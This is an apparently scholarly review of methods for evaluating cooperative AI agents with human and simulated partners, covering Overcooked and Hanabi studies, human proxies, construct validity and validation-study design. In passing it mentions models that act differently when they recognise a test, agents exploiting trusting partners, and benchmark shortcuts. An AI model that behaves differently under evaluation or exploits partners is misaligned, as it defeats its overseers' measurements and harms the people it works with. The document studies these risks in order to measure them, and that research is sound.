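Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, showed this with written tests. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about what characters in stories believe. Training on one benchmark, FANToM, raised its accuracy there from 27% to 91.5%, but its accuracy on OpenToM, which was left out of training, only rose from 59.2% to 59.9%. The model did not improve even on the same FANToM conversations when it had to list the characters who knew a fact instead of answering yes or no.

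The clearest warning came from HiToM, whose questions range from first-order beliefs to beliefs nested four deep. The researchers trained the model on the first three levels:

| | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| After training | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

The model now did best on the questions that should have been hardest, although its training had not included them. The stories all come from templates, and the model had probably learned a pattern in them that is easier to use in the longer questions. Larger models may generalise better than this small one, but testers should look for a shortcut whenever any model's scores rise as a task gets harder.

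The same can happen in a multi-policy environment. An agent may learn what kinds of partner one procedure tends to produce, or where one generator tends to put the pots. Generating a new kitchen for every test stops the agent from relying on memorised routes, but it can still rely on patterns that all the generated kitchens share.

To test transfer, testers need partners from a held-out source, layouts built in a different way, and a task that requires the same ability but rewards a different action. They should also repeat the control runs after training, because an agent that can't see its partner may fail at first but succeed after a billion more steps. If it does, a high score in that environment no longer shows that an agent pays attention to its partner.

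## Testing agents with human partners

Many cooperative agents are ultimately meant to work with people. Unlike held-out programs, people learn as they play, lose patience and form opinions about their partners, so an experiment with people has to control for practice and expectations. It can also measure whether participants would want the same partner again.

### Recruiting and preparing the players

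The results depend heavily on who plays. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* recruited 73 people aged 19 to 72 through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and paid them $11 for a session that typically took 34 minutes. Mirakhor recruited 30 members of a board-game club who had never played Hanabi. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) included experts who had each played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. Two AI agents did better overall than these experts with unfamiliar partners of mixed skill. The agents tended to do best with non-experts, while the experts were clearly better with other experts. A study that recruited only one of these groups could have reached a different conclusion.

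Players also need practice before the first scored game, or their beginner mistakes will count against the first agent they play with. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used instruction screens followed by a single-player tutorial. Practising alone teaches players the controls without giving them habits from a particular partner.

### Assigning partners

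The simplest design gives each person one agent. Carroll and colleagues did this with 60 people, so nobody's experience with one agent could affect their play with another. But differences between people add noise to the comparison. Suppose scores vary between people with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each person's scores with the two agents have a correlation of 0.6. With 30 people, the standard error of the difference between the agents is about 1.1 points if half the people play with each agent, and 0.5 if everyone plays with both. Giving each person one agent would require five times as many people for the same precision.

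Most recent studies have every participant play with every agent. The order must vary, because people improve with practice and may get tired. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 40 people each played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven agents in each of five Overcooked kitchens. The researchers counterbalanced the order by spreading each agent's games evenly over early and late positions. They also drew the agents from five training runs per method, so that one lucky run could not decide the result.

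These 1,400 games are not independent, since a skilled player raises the score in all 35 of their games. The analysis should compare each person's results with one agent against their results with the others.

Short games can also end before an agent's adaptation shows. Many Overcooked studies use games of 400 or 600 timesteps, but *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* used games of 2,400 timesteps (four minutes), partly to give agents time to adapt. *CooT* (2025) had 36 people play eight games in a row with each of four agents.

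People also adapt over repeated games. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, a 2026 paper on a browser platform for such experiments, reports that pairs of people improved from game to game in Overcooked, while the scores of people paired with an AI stayed level. In the human-AI pairs, however, the share of dishes the person delivered changed, so a tester who recorded only the total score would have missed a change in how the pair divided the work.

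A team can also include more than one person. In *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), some of the 30 participants played in teams of two people and one AI. Such a team could do well because the two people coordinate with each other and work around the AI, so the tester should also record how well the two people do without it.

### Hiding which agent is which

Players who know that one agent is the researchers' new method may treat it differently. Kang and colleagues hid the methods' names. *CooT* identified the agents only by colour, so people could rank them without knowing which method each one used.

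Hiding whether a partner is human at all takes more work. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* gave all the players random usernames and made its agents wait before acting. Without the delays, players could have recognised an agent by its speed. The wait tended to be longer when no move clearly ranked above the others for the agent, as a person might hesitate over a close choice.

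### Scores, ratings and preferences

The team's score is the obvious first measure. Kang and colleagues also counted blocked movements per delivery, which can show that a pair succeeded despite constantly getting in each other's way.

Ratings from human partners capture aspects of teamwork that the game score leaves out. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity*, which presents the CECP method, players rated statements such as "The agent frequently got in my way" from 1 to 5 after each game. In other studies, participants answer questions about trust and mental workload. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents two questionnaires for two topics that are often mixed together. One covers how cooperative the partner seemed during a single task, including whether it was predictable and open to guidance. The other covers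 whether the person felt part of a team, including how much they contributed. In three studies with 409 people, both questionnaires distinguished better partners from worse ones. There are also versions about human partners, so researchers can compare people and AI directly.

People's preferences among AI partners do not always match team performance. In 2021, Siu and colleagues found that people playing Hanabi preferred a rule-based partner to a learned one, although teams did not score higher with it. A larger study with 241 people, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), found that the team's final score only weakly predicted how much people liked their partner, and that self-play and cross-play scores were weak to moderate predictors.

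Siu and colleagues also measured how often each agent made a move that looked irrational, such as discarding a card that earlier hints had shown to be playable. They conclude that training should discourage such moves as well as reward high scores. This is plausible, since a person who sees such a move may stop trusting the agent's later hints. However, the evidence is limited because people played with only eight agents, one of which moved at random. Recruiting more people would make each agent's rating more precise without adding agents to the comparison.

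Testers should therefore report scores and preferences separately, because people may not use an agent they dislike and may like one that does the job badly.

### Results in Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues compared an agent trained with a model of human play to two agents trained without human data, one by self-play and one with a population of other agents. With real people, the agent trained with the human model did best in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the better of the other agents in the remaining two. In some cases, it and its human partner also outscored pairs of people.

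The newest of these experiments, the CECP study from November 2026, assigned each person to one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, where they played one 200-timestep game with each of six agents. CECP, which trains with varied partners in varied kitchens, scored significantly higher than the other five agents in both kitchens. People also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. The statistical test for the scores treated the games as if different people had played with each agent. Treating them this way usually makes a real difference harder to detect, so it is unlikely to explain CECP's lead.

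Kang and colleagues' method, State-Blocked Coordination (SBC), keeps the kitchen unchanged but penalises training partners for approaching certain situations. Partners with different penalties find different ways to do the job, and the main agent learns to work with them. SBC scored highest when paired with people in all five kitchens. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for smooth coordination.

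SBC and CECP both beat Fictitious Co-Play and self-play across varied kitchens, but neither study tested the other's method, so it is unclear which works better with people. Kang and colleagues tuned two of SBC's settings for each kitchen but mostly used published implementations of the methods they compared it with, so the tuning could explain part of SBC's lead.

### BEACON and Hanabi

Before the newest methods, Hanabi agents scored lower with human partners than people did with each other. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that the highest average a rule-based agent had achieved with people was 15 points, compared with 17 for pairs of people on the website Hanab.live.

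BEACON, which Mirakhor presented in June 2026, starts from recorded games between AI agents. It sorts the games into groups that seem to follow different conventions, trains a specialist on each group, and trains a main agent to work with all the specialists. The main agent then practises further by simulating the cards it might hold and how each specialist would continue the game.

The 30 players in Mirakhor's study each played three games with BEACON, three with a self-play agent called SAD, and three with an agent trained by off-belief learning (OBL). OBL first trains an agent to act on what the game reveals, without relying on a partner's conventions. It then trains further levels of the agent, each on the assumption that its partner plays like the previous level. The order of partners was random, and every agent played with the same shuffled decks, so none benefited from easier cards.

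People averaged 17.48 points with BEACON, 17.02 with the fourth level of OBL and 2.14 with SAD. The difference between BEACON and OBL was not significant (p = 0.23), but this does not prove they are equally good. If the reported spreads of 3.27 and 2.80 are standard deviations and each person's two scores were unrelated, the 95% interval for the difference would be about −1.1 to 2.0 points. The result is still useful because BEACON needed 3.2 to 5.9 billion training steps, while OBL needed about 24.5 billion.

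### Building a human proxy

Recruiting people to test every new agent is slow, and different studies rarely use the same players. A human proxy, which is a program trained to play like a person, can stand in for these players. Some test suites, including *JaxAHT*, already have partners derived from human play. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) introduces a public test for Hanabi with four human proxies, two for two-player games and two for three-player games.

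Researchers first used behavioural cloning to train policies that imitate the players in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from Hanab.live. In three-player games with copies of themselves, these policies scored zero about 71% of the time, because a few mistakes led to positions that were rare in the training data.

The researchers then improved the imitators by reinforcement learning while penalising them for moving away from human play. The quantity to minimise was

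L = (1 − λ) L_RL + λ D_KL(π_BC ‖ π_HP)

Here L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, π_BC is the original imitator and π_HP is the proxy. D_KL is zero when the imitator and the proxy give every move the same probability, and grows as they diverge. The weight λ sets the balance between good play and human-like play. After this step, the three-player proxies scored zero in only about 0.3% of games.

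Gaining this reliability meant losing some accuracy. The two-player proxies predicted the exact human move 63% of the time, compared with 66% and 71% for the imitators they came from. The human move was among the proxies' four most likely choices 95% of the time. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did, and had a similar amount of information about the cards they played.

To enter the challenge, researchers register their experiment in advance and get a single run of 1,000 games. They never receive the proxies themselves, which makes it harder to tune an agent to them. These are the first two-player results:

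| Agent | Average score | Median score | Error in predicting human moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBL, fourth level | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 |
| Best response to an imitator | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the players' conventions | 9.91 | 0 | Not tested |
| Imitator | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 |

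OBL did best, although it used no human games. The imitator predicted people's moves most accurately but was the worst partner, so predicting a person well is not enough to play well with them. The entrants that used human data had only 1,858 two-player games. When the researchers trained a best response to an imitator of the full dataset, it averaged 22.59. A shortage of data therefore seems to explain much of the gap between 19.41 and the proxies' own average of 22.76.

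### What proxies and simulated users miss

The Hanabi proxies can only represent the people in their data, and all the games in that data follow the H-Group conventions, a collection of strategies that regular players on the site learn. In the two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released, the average score is 23.37 and the lowest is 13. The proxies are therefore a reasonable model of practised players, but it is doubtful that they represent beginners like those in Mirakhor's study. The fourth level of OBL averaged 21.04 with the proxies and 17.02 with those beginners, and much of the difference may come from the beginners' inexperience rather than from errors in the proxies.

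Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked proxies have a similar bias. The researchers discarded games in which a pair scored less than roughly what one person could alone. This removed players who may have been inattentive, but also some who were struggling. They had only 12 to 17 usable games per kitchen. The resulting models sometimes kept walking into a partner, so the researchers made them take a random action after three steps in the same place.

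These models also can't learn during a game. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agent kept to one route to the serving counter, even when a person was in the way. Real players learned to move aside, but the proxy could not. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is why the self-play agents' disadvantage was smaller with people than with the proxy. Testing with a fixed proxy can therefore understate how well an inflexible but predictable agent works with people. The Hanabi proxies take a partner's earlier moves into account, but they don't learn from one game to the next.

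The CECP study provides some evidence that less trained agents can partly stand in for less experienced people. The researchers trained a classifier to predict, from the agent's internal activity, whether its AI partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training. When they applied the classifier to games with people, those it classed as late-stage partners reported the most experience with Overcooked, though the relationship was loose.

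Language models can simulate human partners who converse with the agent, such as the shoppers in *Beyond Oracle Communication*. Fluent messages are weak evidence that a simulated user is realistic. A simulated shopper might explain what it wants more clearly than a real shopper would, or keep answering questions long after a real shopper would have left. Testers should compare how often simulated and real users withhold a requirement, change their minds and give up on the same tasks with the same agent.

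A written description of human habits may not be enough for a language model to reproduce them. DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, averaged 5.43 points in the two-player Hanabi challenge when told only the state of the game. Adding a description of the human players' conventions raised its average to 9.91, but the model still scored zero in at least half of its 100 games. It would have been a poor substitute for those players, although newer models may do much better.

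### Whether simulated partners and people rank agents alike

Carroll and colleagues' agents ranked in broadly the same order with the human proxy as with people. In both 2026 Overcooked studies, the new method ranked first with human proxies and with people. This is encouraging, but agreement on the best agent is little evidence that a proxy ranks the others correctly, which matters to a tester choosing between the second and third agents.

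Mirakhor's results show how badly simulated partners can mislead when they don't come from human data. The table gives average Hanabi scores, using the version of BEACON that learned from medium-skill games. The version that learned from expert games gives the same order in every row:

| Partner | BEACON | OBL, fourth level | SAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| People new to Hanabi | 17.48 | 17.02 | 2.14 |
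| Agents trained by other methods | 13.48 | 4.44 | 7.15 |
| Imitators of medium-skill AI agents | 7.12 | 2.49 | 3.02 |
| Imitators of expert AI agents | 11.18 | 1.99 | 2.82 |
| Agents from other runs of the same method | 24.13 | 23.76 | 2.52 |

SAD scored higher than OBL with all three kinds of simulated partner from outside the agent's own method, but with people, OBL scored almost 15 points more than SAD. A tester who had used those simulated partners to decide which agents to try with people could have rejected OBL. The ranking probably reversed because the AI partners had their own conventions, which OBL could not interpret, while beginners had none. Mirakhor did not test this explanation.

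OBL scored highest with Dizdarević and colleagues' proxies, which learned from people. Their comparison did not include SAD, but their own self-play agent scored less than half as much as OBL. Together, the two studies suggest that the source of a simulated partner's behaviour matters more than its skill, since even tests with imitators of expert AI agents produced the wrong ranking.

In Mirakhor's study, cross-play between runs of the same method ranked the methods in the same order as tests with people did. But it isn't a safe substitute for testing with people, because Hu and colleagues' self-play bot did well in this kind of cross-play and much worse with human partners.

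Proxies are most useful for finding obvious failures and shortening a long list of candidates before the agents play with people. The human experiment should still include one or two agents that ranked low with the proxies, because otherwise the tester can't find out whether any of the low-ranked agents are good partners for people.

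## Designing a study that validates the benchmark

Playing Hanabi well with people doesn't show that an agent can cooperate with them on other tasks. A company that wants an agent for its software team needs to know whether a high score on a cooperation benchmark means the agent will help that team. To validate the benchmark, researchers have to compare agents' scores on it with how well the same agents do in other settings.

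### Evidence that a score measures cooperation

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. For a test of cooperation, the main kinds of evidence are:

- Convergent validity: agents that score well also do well on other tests of cooperation.
- Discriminant validity: the score doesn't simply follow some other ability, such as programming skill.
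- Predictive validity: the score predicts later results in real joint work, such as whether a team delivers a program that runs.
- Response to changes: the score falls when agents can no longer see what their partners do, and stays about the same when the tester renames the rooms.

The Melting Pot contest had a problem with discriminant validity because its high-ranking entries stood out in scenarios that required none of the cooperative skills.

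Many benchmark designers offer little evidence of any kind that their benchmarks are valid. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 53% of the papers presented evidence of validity, and even a suggestion that the design captured what users want was enough to count. About 35% compared the benchmark with similar ones, 31% compared it with a more realistic setting, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review stops at 2024, before CooperBench or EnactToM existed.

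Several of Bean and colleagues' eight recommendations apply directly to teamwork. One is to define the ability and score its parts separately. Another is to measure any other skill the task requires. For example, if agents have to send their moves in a strict format, the tester should separately check how often each agent gets the format right, since formatting errors would otherwise count as bad teamwork.

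### Separating cooperation from general capability

Discriminant validity is especially hard to show for language models. Psychologists often look for a common factor behind many test scores, such as general intelligence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that when this method is applied to language models, the factor tends to mostly reflect model size. Larger models do better at almost everything, so two tests can correlate even if they measure different abilities.

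Suppose a benchmark score and later teamwork each correlate at 0.8 with general capability. They would then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other even if they had nothing else in common. The partial correlation removes this shared part:

r(b,t | c) = [r(b,t) − r(b,c) r(t,c)] / √{[1 − r(b,c)²] [1 − r(t,c)²]}

where b is the benchmark score, t is later teamwork and c is general capability. If the benchmark and teamwork correlate at 0.70, the partial correlation is only 0.17. If they correlate at 0.80, it is 0.44.

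*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that general capability predicts much of a model's performance as a teammate, but models with nearly the same capability can differ by up to 11 points. The benchmark scores each model only on tasks it can solve alone, so a low score is less likely to come from a lack of skill. However, a stronger model solves harder tasks alone, so it may face harder teamwork tasks.

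*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reached a different conclusion. It ran groups of ten copies of the same model and found a correlation of only 0.16 between capability and performance. OpenAI's o3-mini achieved 50% of the best possible result, while the more capable o3 achieved 17%. But the study covered eight models, so the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, which is compatible with a strong relationship in either direction.

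### People who improve their teams

Researchers who study human teams have already built a measure that separates teamwork from individual skill. In *Team Players*, Weidmann and Deming (2021) first tested people alone on three tasks: finding the highest value of an unknown function, memorising words, images and stories, and recognising patterns in shapes. They then randomly assigned people to groups of three to do group versions of the same tasks. Each group had one member from each of the top, middle and bottom thirds of the people present, ranked by skill. The final sample had 255 people, each of whom worked in three or four of the 343 groups.

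The researchers used the solo scores to predict how well each group would do:

G(g,k) = α(k) Σᵢ X(i,k) + ε(g,k)

Here G(g,k) is the score of group g on task k, X(i,k) is member i's solo score on that task, α(k) is the weight of solo skill, and ε(g,k) is the part of the group's score that solo skill does not predict. A person's "team player index" is the average of ε(g,k) over the groups the person joined. If solo skill predicts 60 points for each of someone's four groups, and the groups score 64, 61, 63 and 60, that person's index is +2.

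The index resembles VORP, but it also subtracts the effect of individual skill. The factory agent that made five parts instead of three had a VORP of +2, but its index would be about zero because its solo output predicts the two extra parts.

Weidmann and Deming found that a person one standard deviation above average on the index raised a group's score by 0.13 standard deviations after adjusting for solo skill, and by 0.24 without that adjustment. The smaller effect was about 65% of the effect of a similar difference in task skill. The index was unrelated to IQ (correlation 0.05) but had a correlation of 0.16 with a test of recognising emotions from photographs of people's eyes.

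The evidence that the index predicts performance on a new task is weaker. In 85 groups that tried to break a code, a rise of one standard deviation in the group's average index went with a rise of 0.145 in its score, but with a p-value of 0.185. Weidmann and Deming still treat the code-breaking task as validation. Their best result came from groups with at least one outstanding team player (p = 0.041), but this was one of several alternatives to their preregistered analysis. The study is good evidence that people differ as teammates, but it does not establish how well four short sessions can identify the good ones.

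### Testing human leaders with AI followers

A later experiment is closer to a validation study because it compared a cheap test with a more realistic one. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) had 249 people each lead six groups of humans and six groups of AI agents running on GPT-4o. About half the leaders started with the human groups and the rest with the AI groups.

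In each group, a leader and three followers solved puzzles such as working out why a machine had broken. Every member had some clues that nobody else had, and followers could talk only to the leader. The leader then gave a probability for each of five possible answers.

The leaders' average scores with human followers and with AI followers correlated at 0.67. Chance variation in scores lowers such a correlation, which can be corrected by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that is not due to chance. The corrected correlation was 0.81. After Weidmann and colleagues removed the effects of puzzle-solving skill, IQ and typing speed, the correlation was 0.52 before the correction for chance and 0.69 after it.

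The AI version cost $23 per participant and the human version $114. However, the AI version missed some of what leaders do. Leaders who expressed more positive emotion did better with human followers, but this made less difference with AI followers.

The experiment supports using AI partners to measure how well people lead, at least on this kind of puzzle. Both tests used the same kind of puzzle, so the correlation between them does not show that either one predicts success in a real job. Weidmann and colleagues say the crucial next step is to test whether they do.

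The leaders also affected their groups much more than the team players had. After adjusting for individual skills, a good leader raised the score by about 0.55 standard deviations, probably because all the information had to pass through the leader. A tester can make differences between agents easier to detect by giving the focal agent a central role like this, but the results would then apply mainly to that role.

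### Which abilities predict working well with AI

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) asked whether the people who solve problems best alone also work best with an AI. It analysed data from *ChatBench*, in which 667 people answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B. *ChatBench* had found that how accurate a model is on its own does not predict how accurate a person and the model are together.

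Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama raised it by 16. People alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly and Llama alone only 39%, so the gain with Llama did not come just from copying its answers. People's ability alone and their ability with AI correlated at 0.34 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.54). Among people who answered six questions alone instead of three, the correlation was 0.64. Solo ability was easier to estimate for this group, so the two abilities may be more strongly correlated than 0.34.

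Language models also rated how far each person's messages took account of what the AI knew. Higher ratings predicted better results with the AI, but did not clearly predict better results when the person worked alone. Riedl and Weidmann treat the ratings as a measure of theory of mind, but a detailed message can get a better answer whether or not its writer thought about what the AI knew. They acknowledge that they can't establish cause and effect. The ratings also need validation, because individual human raters hardly agreed with each other (0.13 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), although the language models agreed closely.

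Riedl and Weidmann ran a useful check on their method by applying it to data from 1,621 people who had received fixed advice from an AI and could not reply to it. These people improved only on questions that the AI got right, and did worse than people working alone on every question that it got wrong. In the conversations, people improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself. The method therefore does not always show a benefit from collaboration, although the two datasets also differ in their questions and AI systems.

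### Differences between people and AI agents

Some problems in the human studies are easier to solve with AI agents. People learn, get tired and remember their former teammates, so each can join only a few groups, but a tester can reset an agent hundreds of times.

Two other problems are harder, and both arise because the study samples AI agents rather than people. Language models may be less independent of each other than people chosen at random, who have mostly led separate lives. Two models may have learned from much of the same text, or one may be a smaller version of the other. It is also less clear what counts as one case, because an AI agent is a combination of a model, instructions, tools and a computing budget, and changing any of them may change how well it cooperates.

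A test that works for people may measure something different in an AI. People who are better at recognising emotions in photographs tend to be better team players, but a model could learn to label the emotions without becoming a better teammate.

A study that uses only AI partners could also undervalue an agent that motivates people. In the memory task, most groups gave each member different material to memorise, so teammates could not help each other directly. People still remembered more when their teammates were better at recognising emotions. Weidmann and Deming suggest that good team players make others try harder. AI partners may not respond in this way.

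### Ability and disposition

An agent may be able to cooperate but choose not to, or it may use its understanding of a partner to exploit that partner. Ability is what an agent can do, and disposition is what it tends to do. A study should test them under different conditions:

| Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The team shares one reward, and the instructions ask the agent to help | Whether the agent can cooperate |
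| Helping costs nothing, and nobody asks the agent to help | Whether it helps by default |
| Helping lowers the agent's own reward | How much it will give up for others |
| The agent can gain by misleading a trusting partner | Whether it uses its skill to exploit |

Success in the first condition shows that an agent has the ability, but an agent that has it may still fail because it didn't try.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, by Cecilia Elena Tilli, argues that researchers won't learn much about disposition by running more experiments with simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma. One reason is that simple games leave out too much of real life, while in complex ones it is hard to distinguish willingness to cooperate from general reasoning skill. Models also change their behaviour when the wording changes, and may behave differently when they recognise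 a test. The famous games are probably in their training data too. Finally, a model that is bad at pursuing its own goals might cooperate by accident, which would falsely reassure researchers about more capable agents.

Tilli proposes measuring one property at a time, such as whether an agent keeps commitments even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. Researchers can test the same property in many different tasks, which makes the result less dependent on one story or wording. They also have to find out how each property affects interactions between agents. Tilli would keep simulated games to check predictions about these effects.

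The point about accidental cooperation is now less convincing, since recent models consistently defect in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, as a player pursuing its own reward would. There is also evidence that simple games can be informative. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models in six games from behavioural economics. The models' behaviour in the games predicted how accurate, complete and well made their scientific reports were when they worked in teams with a shared budget.

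This supports using games to screen agents for that kind of work. It provides less evidence about Tilli's main concern, which is how agents will behave when their interests conflict and the consequences are serious. Tilli acknowledges that, under Tilli's approach, earlier results may lose their value if researchers leave out or misdefine an important property.

### Setting up the study

Suppose a benchmark scores agents in mixed teams that play short cooperative games, and its designers say the score measures teamwork. The study could test whether, among agents with equal solo skill, those with higher benchmark scores add more to unfamiliar teams doing software and office work.

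The researchers first choose agents from as many model families as possible. They should include agents that are about equally capable but have different benchmark scores, because comparing them reveals the most about teamwork. They then fix each agent's model version, instructions, tools and budget for the whole study.

Next, the researchers choose the real joint tasks before they know how the agents score on the benchmark, because otherwise they might favour tasks on which the high scorers happen to do well. *MAC-Bench* (2026) could supply some of these tasks. It has 48 test tasks in business operations and software engineering, separate development tasks, and fixed limits on time and tokens. In its own experiments, every agent in a team ran on the same model, so the researchers would have to adapt the tasks for mixed teams. They should score the work with hidden tests and include people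 in some of the teams.

Each agent then does every part of the work alone several times, with the same budget it will have in a team. If the researchers measure solo skill badly, they will adjust for only part of it and count the rest as teamwork.

For the team tasks, researchers can follow Weidmann and Deming and divide the agents into thirds by solo skill. Each team gets one agent drawn at random from each third, with no two from the same model family. Over many teams, each agent should take every role equally often. The researchers then estimate all the agents' contributions jointly, so that no agent gets credit for its teammates' skill. The main result is the partial correlation between an agent's benchmark score and its estimated contribution, controlling for general capability.

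### How many agents and teams

A correlation from a small sample is very uncertain. To calculate its 95% interval, researchers usually convert the correlation r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

They then add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of agents, and convert both ends back. For a correlation of 0.6, the results are:

| Independent agents | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 8 | −0.18 to 0.92 |
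| 20 | 0.21 to 0.82 |
| 41 | 0.36 to 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 |

Results from 20 agents would be consistent with the benchmark being anything from a poor predictor to an excellent one, while results from 100 would show that it is at least moderately good.

These figures assume that the agents are independent, and models from one family are not. A rough correction gives the number of independent agents that would provide the same information:

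n / [1 + (m − 1) ρ₁ρ₂]

where m is the number of agents per family, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are numbers from 0 to 1 that describe how similar members of a family are on the benchmark and in real teams. If 100 agents come from ten families of ten, and both similarities are 0.7, they are worth only about 18 independent agents. Writing ten sets of instructions for one model doesn't help much either, because it produces ten close relatives.

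The study also needs enough agents to detect a partial correlation, which is usually smaller than the ordinary correlation. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the study needs about 30 independent agents if the partial correlation is 0.5 and about 86 if it is 0.3. Finding 86 independent agents may be impossible, so a realistic study can probably confirm only a strong relationship.

The number of teams is easier to increase. Suppose agents' true contributions vary with a standard deviation of 0.13, as in Weidmann and Deming's study, and chance and teammates make each team's result vary by another 0.6. The reliability of an agent's average over t teams is

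0.13² / (0.13² + 0.6²/t)

With four teams per agent, the reliability is 0.16, and a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.24 even if the benchmark had no error. With 100 teams per agent, the reliability is 0.82 and the correlation would appear as about 0.54. Testing 60 agents in teams of three would then take 2,000 runs. With a limit of 5 million tokens per run, the smallest in *MAC-Bench*, these runs could use up to 10 billion tokens, so the study may need shorter tasks. Adding teams makes each agent's result more precise but doesn't make up for having too few agents.

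### Registering predictions and testing on new tasks

Before running the teams, the researchers should publish their main prediction, their analysis method, their rules for excluding failed runs, and what would count against the benchmark. For example, they might predict a partial correlation of at least 0.3 and agree that the claim has failed if the whole 95% interval lies below 0.3. It is also sensible to require that the benchmark predict team results better than an inexpensive programming test does.

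Researchers should then repeat the test with a new kind of task and with model families they did not use in the first part. If the first tasks were about software, the new one might be writing a report from documents divided among the team members. Weidmann and Deming's code-breaking task served this purpose, but 85 groups were too few for a clear answer. A study with AI agents could include many more groups.

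The researchers can gather evidence without many unrelated models by changing an agent and comparing it with its original version. For example, they could hide partners' messages from an agent in both the benchmark and the real tasks. If the real work suffers but the benchmark score stays the same, the benchmark doesn't measure the use of that information. They could also train an agent until its benchmark score rises, then check whether its teams do better on the real tasks.

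The results may be mixed, so the plan should say in advance how the researchers will interpret each pattern:

| Result | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| The score predicts team results, but not after adjusting for capability | It mainly measures general capability |
| It predicts results with AI partners but not with people | It measures something specific to cooperation between AI agents |
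| It predicts results on the first tasks but not the new ones | It measures skills specific to the first tasks |
| It predicts results when rewards are shared but not when they are separate | It measures ability but not disposition |
| Training raises the score but not the team results | The agent has learned the benchmark's peculiarities |
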